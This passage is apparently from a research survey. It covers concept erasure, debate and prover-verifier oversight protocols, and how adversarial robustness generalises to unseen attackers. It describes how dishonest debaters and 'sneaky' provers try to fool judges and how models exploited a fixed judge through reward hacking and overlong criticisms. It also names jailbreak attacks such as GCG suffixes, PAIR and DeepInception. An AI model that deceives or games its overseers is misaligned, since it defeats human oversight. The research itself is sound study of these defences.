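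Saillenfest and Lemberger's *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) minimises a closely related distance between the class distributions. The method uses a projection, which can't be undone because it discards some directions of the representation entirely. They found they had to run a LEACE step first. Exactly matching the distributions would also make their means equal, but an approximate match can leave a small difference that linear probes can exploit.

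Obliviator, Akbari and colleagues' method, trains a series of small networks. Each one lowers the HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, between the representation and the unwanted attribute, while keeping it high with the original representation and, if available, the task labels. Between networks, a second step rearranges the representation to make the useful information easier to preserve. On biographies and two collections of tweets, probes still predicted the attribute 8 to 14 points above chance after the best earlier method, but only at about chance after Obliviator.

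The same paper shows how a failed probe can mislead. When Akbari and colleagues replaced the series with a single deeper network, their neural probes performed at chance, which would normally count as success. But a support vector machine, another kind of non-linear classifier, reached about 80% accuracy. The researchers then compressed the representation and retrained the neural probes, which did about as well as the support vector machine. The attribute had still been in the representation, but in a form that made the neural probes hard to train. For their main results, they therefore ran ten probes of two kinds and reported the result of the most accurate one.

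### What Simai and colleagues proved

In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, proposed a simpler method with a theorem behind it. An encoder e turns the representation x into a new one, e(x), and a decoder d tries to rebuild x from e(x) together with the attribute value z. Training minimises

average of ‖x − d(e(x), z)‖² + λ × HSIC(e(X), Z)

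The decoder receives the attribute separately, so the encoder can drop it without making reconstruction harder. The encoder has to keep everything else in e(x), or the decoder will fail. Unlike adversarial training, the method has no adversary whose training could stall or lag behind the encoder's.

For the theorem, suppose that the attribute Z and some other information U together determine X, that both can be recovered from X, and that U and Z are independent. If reconstruction is perfect and e(X) is independent of Z, then

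I(X; e(X)) = H(U)

so the new representation keeps all of the other information. No representation that is independent of the attribute could keep more.

The theorem assumes that e(X) is independent of the attribute and shows that nothing else is lost. It doesn't show that training ever reaches independence, and Simai and colleagues say that their guarantees apply to representations that meet the ideal conditions, not to the outcome of a finite training run. By contrast, a developer can satisfy the condition of the theorem behind LEACE exactly on a given dataset by applying a formula.

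### What they measured

Experiments are needed to show whether a real erased representation comes close to independence. Simai and colleagues mainly used a neural probe with five hidden layers, the strongest they had found, and added three other probes as a check. The baseline in the table is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. The race labels are based on each tweet's dialect.

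| Probe | Gender in biographies | Race in tweets (mention dataset) | Race in tweets (sentiment dataset) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Neural network, four layers | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

On the biographies, the three extra probes scored within 0.6 to 3.1 points of the baseline. This is a much better result than for kernelized erasure of word representations, against which a small network had achieved 97%. Trying several kinds of probe proved useful on the mention dataset, where the neural network was 2.8 points above the baseline but a nearest-neighbour probe, which looks up the most similar examples, was about 7 points above it.

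A probe that is only seven points above chance is nearly harmless when applied to a single tweet, but an attacker who has 101 tweets by the same person can run it on each and take a majority vote. If the errors were independent, a probe with 57.3% accuracy per tweet would classify the person correctly about 93% of the time. Errors on one person's tweets are probably correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but small leaks from many tweets can still add up to a large leak about the person.

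The researchers also tested independence with a permutation test, which doesn't require choosing a probe. The test shuffles the attribute labels many times and checks whether the real labels give a higher HSIC than nearly all the shuffled ones. They ran it on 20 separate samples of tweets for each dataset and sample size. At the 5% level they used, independent data would fail about one test in 20.

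| Tweets per sample | Failures, mention dataset | Failures, sentiment dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The original BERT representations failed every test, even with 1,000 tweets. Erasure lowered the HSIC by a factor of at least 84 on one dataset and 67 on the other. A weak dependence remains, so the trained representations don't meet the theorem's condition on these datasets. A tester who had stopped at 1,000 tweets would have missed it.

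The reported leakage may also be slightly too low. Simai and colleagues trained each version five times and reported the run with the best balance of usefulness and leakage, following the procedure used for Obliviator. Choosing a run partly for its low measured leakage favours runs in which the probes happened to do badly.

An attacker may also know how the developer edited the representations. Simai and colleagues used toxic and non-toxic prompts to test an earlier method that shifts and rescales a model's internal states. Newly trained probes identified toxicity from the edited states with 71.3% accuracy. Anyone who knows the formula can undo the edit, and when the researchers did so, accuracy rose to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for untouched states. Their own encoder compresses the states and has no inverse, and probes reached 77.1% accuracy against it. Some of that accuracy can't be removed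 without destroying content, since the topic of a prompt alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy.

### The cost in usefulness

A method can erase a concept completely by replacing every representation with zeros, so leakage figures mean little without a measure of how much other information remains. With BERT's original representations of the biographies, a classifier identified the person's profession 80.5% of the time. In one of Simai and colleagues' strongest settings, this fell to 72.3%, and accuracy at predicting gender was 54.7%. Weaker settings kept profession accuracy at 76–77% but leaked more information about gender.

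In the same comparison, Obliviator lost more accuracy on professions. At a gender accuracy of about 56%, it kept 56% accuracy on professions, or 61% when it could use the profession labels during erasure, compared with 74% for the newer method. With representations from Llama, a more recent model, the newer method kept about 81% accuracy on professions, but gender accuracy was around 63%, more than nine points above the baseline. Comparing the usefulness of two methods therefore makes sense only at the same level of leakage.

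Removing a concept can also remove useful information, and some of that loss would occur with any method. If most nurses in a dataset are women, then knowing that someone is a nurse reveals something about their gender, so no representation can keep occupation in full while completely hiding gender. Simai and colleagues' theorem avoids this conflict by assuming that the hidden attribute is independent of everything worth keeping.

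Akbari and colleagues measured the conflict between erasing race and predicting sentiment by varying the correlation between the two in a set of tweets. When race and sentiment were unrelated, erasing race until probes could predict it with only 55% accuracy lowered sentiment accuracy from 75.4% to 74.5%. They then made 80% of the happy tweets African-American English and 80% of the sad ones Standard American English. Erasing race to the same level now lowered sentiment accuracy from 72.4% to 57.8%.

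## Against which opponents does debate protect the judge?

Debate has to protect the judge from a dishonest debater who chooses what to argue, whereas a probe can only read what a model has already computed. Some debate protocols provably protect the judge against any dishonest debater, but only for certain kinds of question, and only if the judge never errs on small points. In experiments, debaters have mostly faced copies of themselves, so there is little evidence about other opponents.

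### The protocol and its theorem

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided:

1. Two agents, Alice and Bob, see a question and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

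If Alice and Bob are asked where someone should go on holiday, Alice might say Alaska and Bob might say Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, rather than compare every feature of the two places. Debate relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

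To study this mathematically, Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with a fast algorithm H that returns 1 if Alice has won. Alice can defend her answer to a question q if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Alice can win if she has an opening statement x₀ and an answer to whatever Bob replies in each round, until the judge H decides for her. If the number of rounds can grow as a power of the question's length, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks a proof from one side can settle the problems in NP, which most researchers believe is a much smaller class.

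Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many lie below 50 and how many above. Her two numbers must add up to 26, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. They split that half the same way, and after about seven rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. For numbers up to 2ⁿ, the debate takes only n rounds. But Bob has to know at each step which half contains an error, and for large n that could mean counting an astronomical number of primes.

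The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies H without error. Under these assumptions, the guarantee holds against any attacker, since the honest side has a strategy that beats every opponent.

### From perfect play to trained play

Training produces only a policy that tends to win against the opponents it faced. Irving and colleagues suggested self-play with one set of weights for both debaters, because if one debater were much stronger, it might tell lies that the other couldn't refute. They acknowledged that real debaters would play imperfectly and that training might go in circles. Both debaters could learn honesty and forget how to expose lies, and then one could return to lying and win for a while. They took some hope from the success of self-play in Go, but newly trained opponents have since beaten the self-play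 programs.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects to the usual theory of oversight for a similar reason. Even if a judge could certify a correct answer, that doesn't show how training would teach a model to produce it. The paper therefore argues that any theory of oversight should centre on learning.

The players in Irving and colleagues' own experiment came closer to perfect play than those in most later ones. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. An honest player and a liar took turns revealing pixels, and each chose its moves by trying 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge. The liar had to commit to a false label in advance, but it was credited with a win if any of the nine false labels would have worked. The judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels. Its accuracy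 fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit.

This liar was an adaptive attacker, since it searched for the best deception against this particular judge. The experiment still differs greatly from an argument in words, because a player could choose misleading pixels but couldn't misreport them, and the honest player could search as hard as the liar.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

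An honest debater with limited computing power can lose even to an opponent no stronger than itself. Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers.

Let x be the product of two primes of 300 digits each. A quick test shows both debaters that x is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor of x. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor x to find out which one. If he guesses, Alice divides the range he chose into ten again, and so on for about 300 rounds. His chance of guessing right every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

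The example assumes that factoring x is infeasible, as the RSA cipher does, but any problem with a flaw that is hard to locate would work. The judge can't reject all long arguments, because many true answers need them. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier debate experiments, so a debater may not need to know cryptography to make one.

### Writing the whole argument out

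*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out the result of every step in a procedure for answering the question. Both debaters know the procedure, and some of its steps call for human judgement. Bob can run it himself, so he knows what each result should be. He points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

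If the procedure takes T steps, the honest side needs time proportional to T log T, while the dishonest side may have unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements the judge needs doesn't grow with T. If human judgement always gives the same answer to the same question, the honest side wins every time. The protocol requires cross-examination, in which the judge can question separate copies of a debater that haven't seen the rest of the exchange.

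Human answers usually vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat each answer as random. They then assume the procedure is stable, or K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of every human answer changes by at most ε, the probability of the procedure's final answer changes by less than Kε. Under this assumption, the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5 against any opponent, and repeating the debate raises that probability.

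The number of human judgements now grows as K² but still doesn't depend on T. Even with K = 1, though, the constants in the published protocol give about 20 million judgements for a single check. The theorem is about growth rates, and better constants may well be possible.

A more basic limitation is that Alice must be able to write everything down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation may be short for an AI system but far too long to write out in a form people can judge. A programmer, for example, would have to document every line of code thoroughly enough to answer every question a reviewer might have. If debaters try to avoid this by breaking down only the parts of the argument they disagree on, they run into obfuscation again.

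### Putting probabilities on the parts

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, keeps the step-by-step breakdown but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of true and false subclaims.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
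4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim, and a human judges the last one.

Alice earns a reward if she correctly predicts the direction of an error, and the reward is proportional to the error's size. In the last round, the error is the difference between Bob's estimate and the human's judgement. In earlier rounds, it is an inconsistency between Bob's estimates in successive rounds.

Suppose Alice's false claim depends on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can answer that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be that one. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true, but the conclusion has no chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the error falls to about one point. Alice's reward is therefore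 small, even though Bob never located the flaw.

Bob, in turn, could defeat true claims by casting a little doubt on every subclaim. To rule this out, an honest Alice needs a ρ-stable argument, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If the conclusion is a majority vote among studies, two-thirds of which support a drug, ρ is 4. If the conclusion needs all of its q subclaims to be true, ρ is q.

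With a stable argument of depth d whose subclaims she can answer, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, even against an estimator with unlimited computing power. For every Alice in a given class, honest or not, there is also a Bob who ensures that

Alice's average payoff ≤ Pr(her answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a small number. Giving wrong answers to a tenth of the questions therefore costs her about a tenth of the payoff. This holds even if her arguments are unstable, so instability can make the protocol reject a true answer but doesn't help a false one.

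In this theorem, *for every* Alice *there is* a Bob, and the proof constructs him by playing that Alice repeatedly against herself. If Alice changes her strategy, a different Bob may be needed. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for an estimator that a developer trains once, freezes, and then uses against a new prover. It suits a training process in which Bob keeps adapting, and even then it covers the average over a set of questions, not each one.

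Bob can also need a lot of computation. Its size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step, and with ten subclaims that factor is about a billion. The training signal may also be weak. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, an honest Alice is guaranteed a payoff of only 1/4,096, and η must be smaller than that for her to be distinguishable from a liar.

The first version of the proof contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error, and the revised paper dates from July 2026.

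### A guarantee against every prover

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then found a protocol with a stronger guarantee, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice again splits her claim into subclaims, but she also answers each one. Bob first checks how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, and they continue with that one. After d rounds, a human judges the last claim.

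Bob calculates a weight tᵢ for each subclaim i from the structure of the argument. Every set of answers whose reversal would overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights, and Bob picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ divided by that sum.

If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would overturn it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The same argument applies in every round, which gives

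Pr(Alice loses) ≥ 1/ρ^d

for any false claim. Say she claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion that needs a majority. Reversing 17 of them would overturn it, so each gets a weight of 1/17, and the sum is about 3.9. If she claims only 50 supporting papers, reversing any one is enough, the sum is 50, and she loses for relying on such a delicate argument.

With ρ = 4 and d = 5, a single debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/1,024, so about 3,070 repetitions give a 95% chance of catching it. Checking the whole argument, with 99 subclaims at each step, would mean examining about 9.5 billion claims.

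Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, because his strategy depends only on the structure of the argument. So it doesn't matter how clever Alice is or whether anyone has trained against her before. Honesty is also the best strategy on each question, not just on average. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that can learn about human judgement only by asking questions can do much better.

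| Protocol | Honest side's computing power | Dishonest side's computing power | Condition on the argument | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Unlimited | Unlimited | Problem in PSPACE | Honest side wins with perfect play |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Polynomial | Unlimited | Alice can write it all out; K is small if human answers vary | Honest side wins, or wins with probability at least 3/5 if human answers vary |
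| Prover-estimator debate | Estimator needs more than the prover | Limited for the prover, unlimited for the estimator | Stable, for true claims | For each dishonest prover, some estimator wins on average |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | Bob needs only to analyse each step; Alice must solve the subclaims | Unlimited | Stable, for true claims | Bob catches any false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d per debate |

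A true claim with a delicate argument still loses in the last protocol unless the limit ρ is high, and a high limit requires many more repetitions. Most mathematical proofs are delicate because one false step can invalidate the whole proof.

All four theorems also treat the judge's answer to the final small question as the truth. In the models from 2023 onwards, human judgement depends only on the question, possibly with some randomness, so nothing a debater says can influence it. "Every opponent" therefore means every opponent who can't talk the judge into a wrong answer at the last step, which could exclude a persuasive liar.

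### Verifiers that learn and verifiers that stay fixed

A developer can also drop the second debater and train a judge to resist a single dishonest one. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a large model writes solutions to school maths problems and a smaller verifier scores them. The large model is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier when it plays the "helpful" prover, and for incorrect ones that do so when it plays the "sneaky" prover. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier rounds.

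Their definition of soundness requires the verifier to reject every incorrect solution from any prover in the same model family as the helpful one. They argue that a verifier needs to be robust only to the kind of model that answers the questions. This is reasonable for debate because the developer chooses which models take part, whereas anyone can send a jailbreak. But the family includes every prover that further training might produce, and the verifier was trained against only a few of them.

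Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training new provers that played only the sneaky role against finished verifiers, using three different reward schemes. Verifiers from later rounds took longer to fool. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack on verifiers from after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the attacks kept succeeding until the fourth round.

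These results show some transfer to new provers and new rewards, though only up to 8,000 steps. Kirchner and colleagues call their attacks "far from complete" and know of no simple way to test robustness against the whole family. The method also failed to make verifiers more robust when they were as large as the prover, perhaps because a sneaky prover can then predict the verifier's mistakes more easily.

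Self-proving models, from Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, have a verifier that doesn't learn at all. It is a fixed algorithm V from a proof system. Lecture slides from MIT give the soundness condition: for every input x, every incorrect output y and every prover P,

Pr(P convinces V to accept y as the answer to x) ≤ δ

Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and gives the equation 212 − 159 = 53 as proof. The verifier checks the equation and checks that 53 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both must also divide their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. A false answer can't pass this kind of check, regardless of who gives it or how they learned to argue.

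Training affects only how often the model gives a correct answer with a valid proof. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025), a later version of the paper, emphasises that the model's success is an average over inputs, while the verifier's soundness holds in the worst case. A badly trained model will fail to convince the verifier, but the verifier will accept a wrong answer from it with probability at most δ.

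Someone must first supply the proof system, which is a drawback because nobody has one for questions like whether a contract is fair. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) therefore distinguishes its learned verifiers from hand-crafted ones like those of Amit and colleagues.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends proofs by a single prover to computations that consult an outside source, such as human judgement. It distinguishes proofs from arguments, which are secure only against provers that run in polynomial time. Li and colleagues describe a related construction by Chen and others that works if the computation tolerates a small share of wrong human answers, or if the answers follow a simple algebraic rule.

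### Experiments on judges

Most experiments before 2025 gave the debaters extra information, not greater ability. The judge answered questions about a short story that only the debaters could read and quote. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that debate between models optimised to be persuasive helped both human and AI judges reach the right answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) trained the debaters through self-play and found that the judge's accuracy improved.

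Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in early studies were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters. A human consultant could often mislead the judge by obscuring the relevant evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recounts that debate's advantage shrank when Kenton and others extended the comparison in 2024 to mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge was weaker than the debaters rather than less informed.

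*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the largest recent training experiment. One model plays two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice solves a competition-style maths problem, and Bob criticises her solution. A weaker model, which stays fixed throughout training, acts as the judge and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, and Bob's is the rest.

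| Training method | Alice's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the true answers | 77.3% |

The gain of two points is modest, and Bob's effect later in training matters more. Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge, so her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and Alice's accuracy held near its peak. This stability is valuable because a developer without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training.

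Kenton and colleagues got these results only after limiting the length of Bob's criticism. Bob was supposed to protect the judge, but in preliminary runs without a limit, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers expect debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also report that a critic in a similar experiment by Wells and others learned to win with spurious objections.

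A limit of 150 words or less fixed the problem in these runs by narrowing the range of opponents, not by making the judge harder to fool. This is legitimate if the developer can enforce the limit, but the judge may have other weaknesses that an opponent can exploit within 150 words. The limit also prevents an honest critic from explaining a complicated flaw.

Debate may affect human and AI judges differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with weaker AI judges, all on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate made the human judges more accurate, but its effect on the AI judges ranged from a significant improvement to a decline. The human gains may therefore not carry over to training that uses an AI judge to save money.

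Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how easily a debater can manipulate human judges. They used a language model to write 68 dialogues about detective mysteries with known culprits, and varied the debaters' use of tactics such as anchoring (fixing an early impression in the judge's mind), jargon and long-windedness. These tactics affected the judges' verdicts. This is evidence against the assumption that human judgement depends only on the question, although the dialogues were scripted and no debater was learning from the judge's reactions.

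There is little direct evidence on whether debate protects the judge against opponents from outside the training run. A good test would be to freeze a trained honest debater and its judge, then train a new dishonest debater against both, as Tseng and colleagues did with Go programs. None of the debate experiments described here did this. Kirchner and colleagues came closest, but their new provers faced only a verifier, with no honest debater to point out the errors.

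## When does protection extend beyond the attackers used in training?

Few developers test a defence against newly trained opponents, and nobody can test it against all of them, so it would help to know in advance when protection extends beyond the class of attackers used in training. Researchers have found several conditions under which it does, but most of their proofs concern simplified models or idealised attackers, and the gains they have measured on real systems are partial.

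### Attackers inside the trained class

Protection extends to a new attacker if the attackers used in training could do everything the new one can. For example, a filter that erases up to 20 tokens also handles a five-token suffix. Similarly, a defense that holds against attackers who have the model's weights also holds against ordinary users, because those attackers can do everything an ordinary user can.

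The guarantee still depends on how well the developer searched the class for its worst attack, and training against a very wide class as a precaution can weaken protection against some of the attacks in it. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that ordinary adversarially trained image networks do substantially worse when the changes made to images at test time differ in size from those used in training. A network trained against large changes may therefore do worse against small changes than a network trained against small ones.

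A few methods cover such a wide class of attackers that few fall outside it. Examples include making a representation statistically independent of an attribute and filtering a subject out of the training data.

### A bound for attackers outside the class

Usually the real attacker has options that training didn't cover. Let L_S be a model's average loss when every input receives the worst change in the trained class S. Let L_T be the same for a larger class T, which also includes the real attacker's changes. The developer can at best measure L̂_S, the average for S over a limited set of examples. Dai and colleagues split the difference between the loss that matters and the measured one into two parts:

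L_T − L̂_S = (L_T − L_S) + (L_S − L̂_S)

The first part comes from training against the wrong attackers, and measuring on more examples doesn't reduce it. The second part is sampling error, which shrinks as the developer collects more examples.

To bound the first part, Dai and colleagues treat the model as a feature extractor h, which turns an input into a list of numbers, followed by a simple classifier. They define the variation of h over a class N as

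V(h, N) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ]

where N(x) contains the input x and every altered version of it that the class allows. Variation measures how far an attacker can move the features. The bound is

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

Here σ is the largest factor by which the classifier can stretch the distance between two sets of features, and ρ is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the classifier's output. The worst change in T moves the features, on average, by no more than the variation, and the classifier and the loss can magnify this movement by factors of at most σ and ρ, respectively. The loss on the unaltered input is never higher than the worst loss in S, because S includes leaving the input unchanged.

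The bound can be too loose to be useful, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose h is the whole network up to its ten class scores, so that σ is 1. For cross-entropy, the usual loss, ρ is √2. If an attacker can move the scores by a distance of 2, the bound allows the loss to rise by 2.8, which is more than the total loss of 2.3 for a network that gives all ten classes equal probability.

A defender who doesn't know the attacker has a more basic problem, because V(h, T) is a maximum over changes that the defender can't list. Dai and colleagues get around this by assuming that there is an expansion function s. This is an increasing function, with s(0) = 0, such that

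V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S))

for every feature extractor the model could learn. A developer who reduces the variation over S, which is measurable, then also tightens the bound for T.

Whether an expansion function exists depends on T. If h is linear and S and T are ℓ2 balls, with T having twice the radius, the variation over T is twice the variation over S, so s(v) = 2v works. But suppose S allows changes only to the left half of a picture, while T allows changes to both halves. A network that uses only the right half has zero variation over S and may have any amount over T, so no expansion function exists. Dai and colleagues prove this for the extreme case where S allows no changes. When they measured 315 saved versions of a CIFAR-10 network, a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the variation over larger ℓ∞ and ℓ2 classes. They have not proved that this holds for neural networks in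 general.

They then added the variation over S to the training loss as a penalty. The next table gives the results for one CIFAR-10 network design. The last column counts an image only if the network resists the training attack, larger ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, spatial distortion and recolouring.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under the training attack | Under spatial distortion | Under all attacks |
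|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| ℓ2 with variation penalty | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
| ℓ∞ | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| ℓ∞ with variation penalty | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |

The rise from 0.8% to 34.4% shows protection extending to a kind of attack not used in training, though it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about three points. The ℓ∞ network lost ten points for a smaller gain. Even with the penalty, an attacker who can choose among all the attacks fools both networks on almost nine images in ten.

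### Training against a broader class

Another approach is to widen S until it contains most of what an attacker might try. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* aims for the class of all changes that people wouldn't notice. Since no program can consult a human at every training step, the researchers measured the distance between two images as

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖

where φ(x) is the set of internal activations, suitably scaled, that an image network produces for x. To check this measure, they showed people an original image and an altered one for a second each and asked whether they were the same. Across different kinds and sizes of attack, the average distance correlated closely with how often people saw a difference (r = 0.94).

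Perceptual adversarial training solves the usual min-max problem with this distance in place of a norm. On a 100-class portion of ImageNet, the resulting network faced five attacks it had not trained on: ℓ∞, ℓ2, JPEG-based changes, spatial distortion and recolouring. It classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five, compared with 12.3% for the next best network, which was trained against ℓ2 attacks, and 0.5% for one trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

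The lead was smaller on CIFAR-10, where it was feasible to train a rival network directly on the worst of the test attacks for each image. Perceptual training scored 27.8% under the combined attacks and the rival scored 21.4%, though the rival did much better on unaltered images (84.0% against 71.6%). The lead under attack is still surprising, because perceptual training used none of the attacks that the rival was trained on.

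Dai and colleagues object that these attacks weren't unforeseen, because the perceptual attack is the strongest of those tested and its class already contains a large portion of the others. The original data support this objection, since nearly every image on which an ℓ2 or spatial attack could fool the network was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack. This evidence is indirect because it compares which images were vulnerable, not which changes the attacks made. Still, it suggests that most of the gain came from the overlap between the perceptual class and the other attacks. Developers still benefit, because nobody had to list the five attacks in advance. The class doesn't include visible changes, such as adding a patch to the picture.

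Containment also guarantees little if the network does badly against the trained class. The strongest perceptual attack reduced accuracy to 2.4% on the ImageNet portion and to 9.8% on CIFAR-10, although on CIFAR-10 it could use only half the distance allowed in training. Adding Dai and colleagues' variation penalty raised the 9.8% to 30.8%, but accuracy under the four narrower attacks combined rose only from 27.8% to 28.8%. It is unclear how far such a class can be widened, because resistance to one kind of change can conflict with resistance to another.

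### Regularities within one family of attacks

Sometimes the attacks in a family resemble one another enough that training on small ones protects against large ones. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who append a suffix of tokens to a harmful request. They found that training on suffixes of length proportional to √M is enough to resist suffixes of length M. This makes training more practical, because searching for long suffixes takes a lot of compute.

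Their proof concerns a linear transformer, a single attention layer without the nonlinear steps of a real one. Its prompt contains N solved examples of a simple regression problem, followed by a question. The attacker adds M further examples and shifts each by a limited amount. In the bound on the model's squared error, the part due to the attack grows as

N² × M_test² / M_train⁴

where M_train and M_test are the numbers of altered examples in training and in the attack. The exponents follow from what training does to the model. When the attack matters most, training shrinks the model's weights roughly in proportion to 1/M_train², and the squared error depends on the square of the weights. Lengthening the attack increases the error only as M_test². Doubling the training length therefore compensates for an attack four times as long. Smaller weights also make the model rely less on its examples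 in general, including the honest ones.

The theorem gives an upper bound for a simplified version of the training problem and leaves constant factors open, so it doesn't imply that training on 20-token suffixes stops attacks with 400-token suffixes. Fu and colleagues therefore trained five open language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens. Training on 20 tokens reduced the success rate of attacks with suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. For one model, this training took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for 50 tokens.

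When GCG was also the test attack, its success rate closely followed the ratio √M_test / M_train on all five models. For two other suffix attacks, this relationship appeared on only some of the models. Two more attacks mostly failed, regardless of suffix length.

For attacks that don't use suffixes, the results no longer fit the theory. On Vicuna-7B, training on 20-token suffixes cut the success rate of DeepInception, which hides the request in a fictional story, from 76% to zero. It cut the success rate of PAIR, which rewrites the whole request, from 84% to 42%, but training on 50-token suffixes left it at 55%. So training on suffixes gave some protection against both attacks, but making the suffixes longer didn't help against PAIR.

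In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) apply similar mathematics to the gap between training on small changes to embeddings, the numerical vectors that represent words, and facing attacks in text. Some developers train on embeddings because searching for these changes is much faster than searching for text. Fu and Wang prove, again for linear transformers, that the bound on error under attack falls as the changes allowed in training get larger. The bound also depends on how much the model's embedding matrix stretches or shrinks its inputs. If it stretches them a lot, a modest change to the input can move the vectors further than anything in training.

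Models can also generalise from a single example of an attack. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) trained models to respond to a manipulated prompt as they would to the plain one. In one experiment, the manipulation was a list of innocuous biographical facts about Hitler, which can lead a model to answer as him. The trained model was tested on 44 personas, 43 of them absent from training. The version of the method that trains on the model's answers stopped the model from adopting any of these personas and preserved its behaviour with benign figures.

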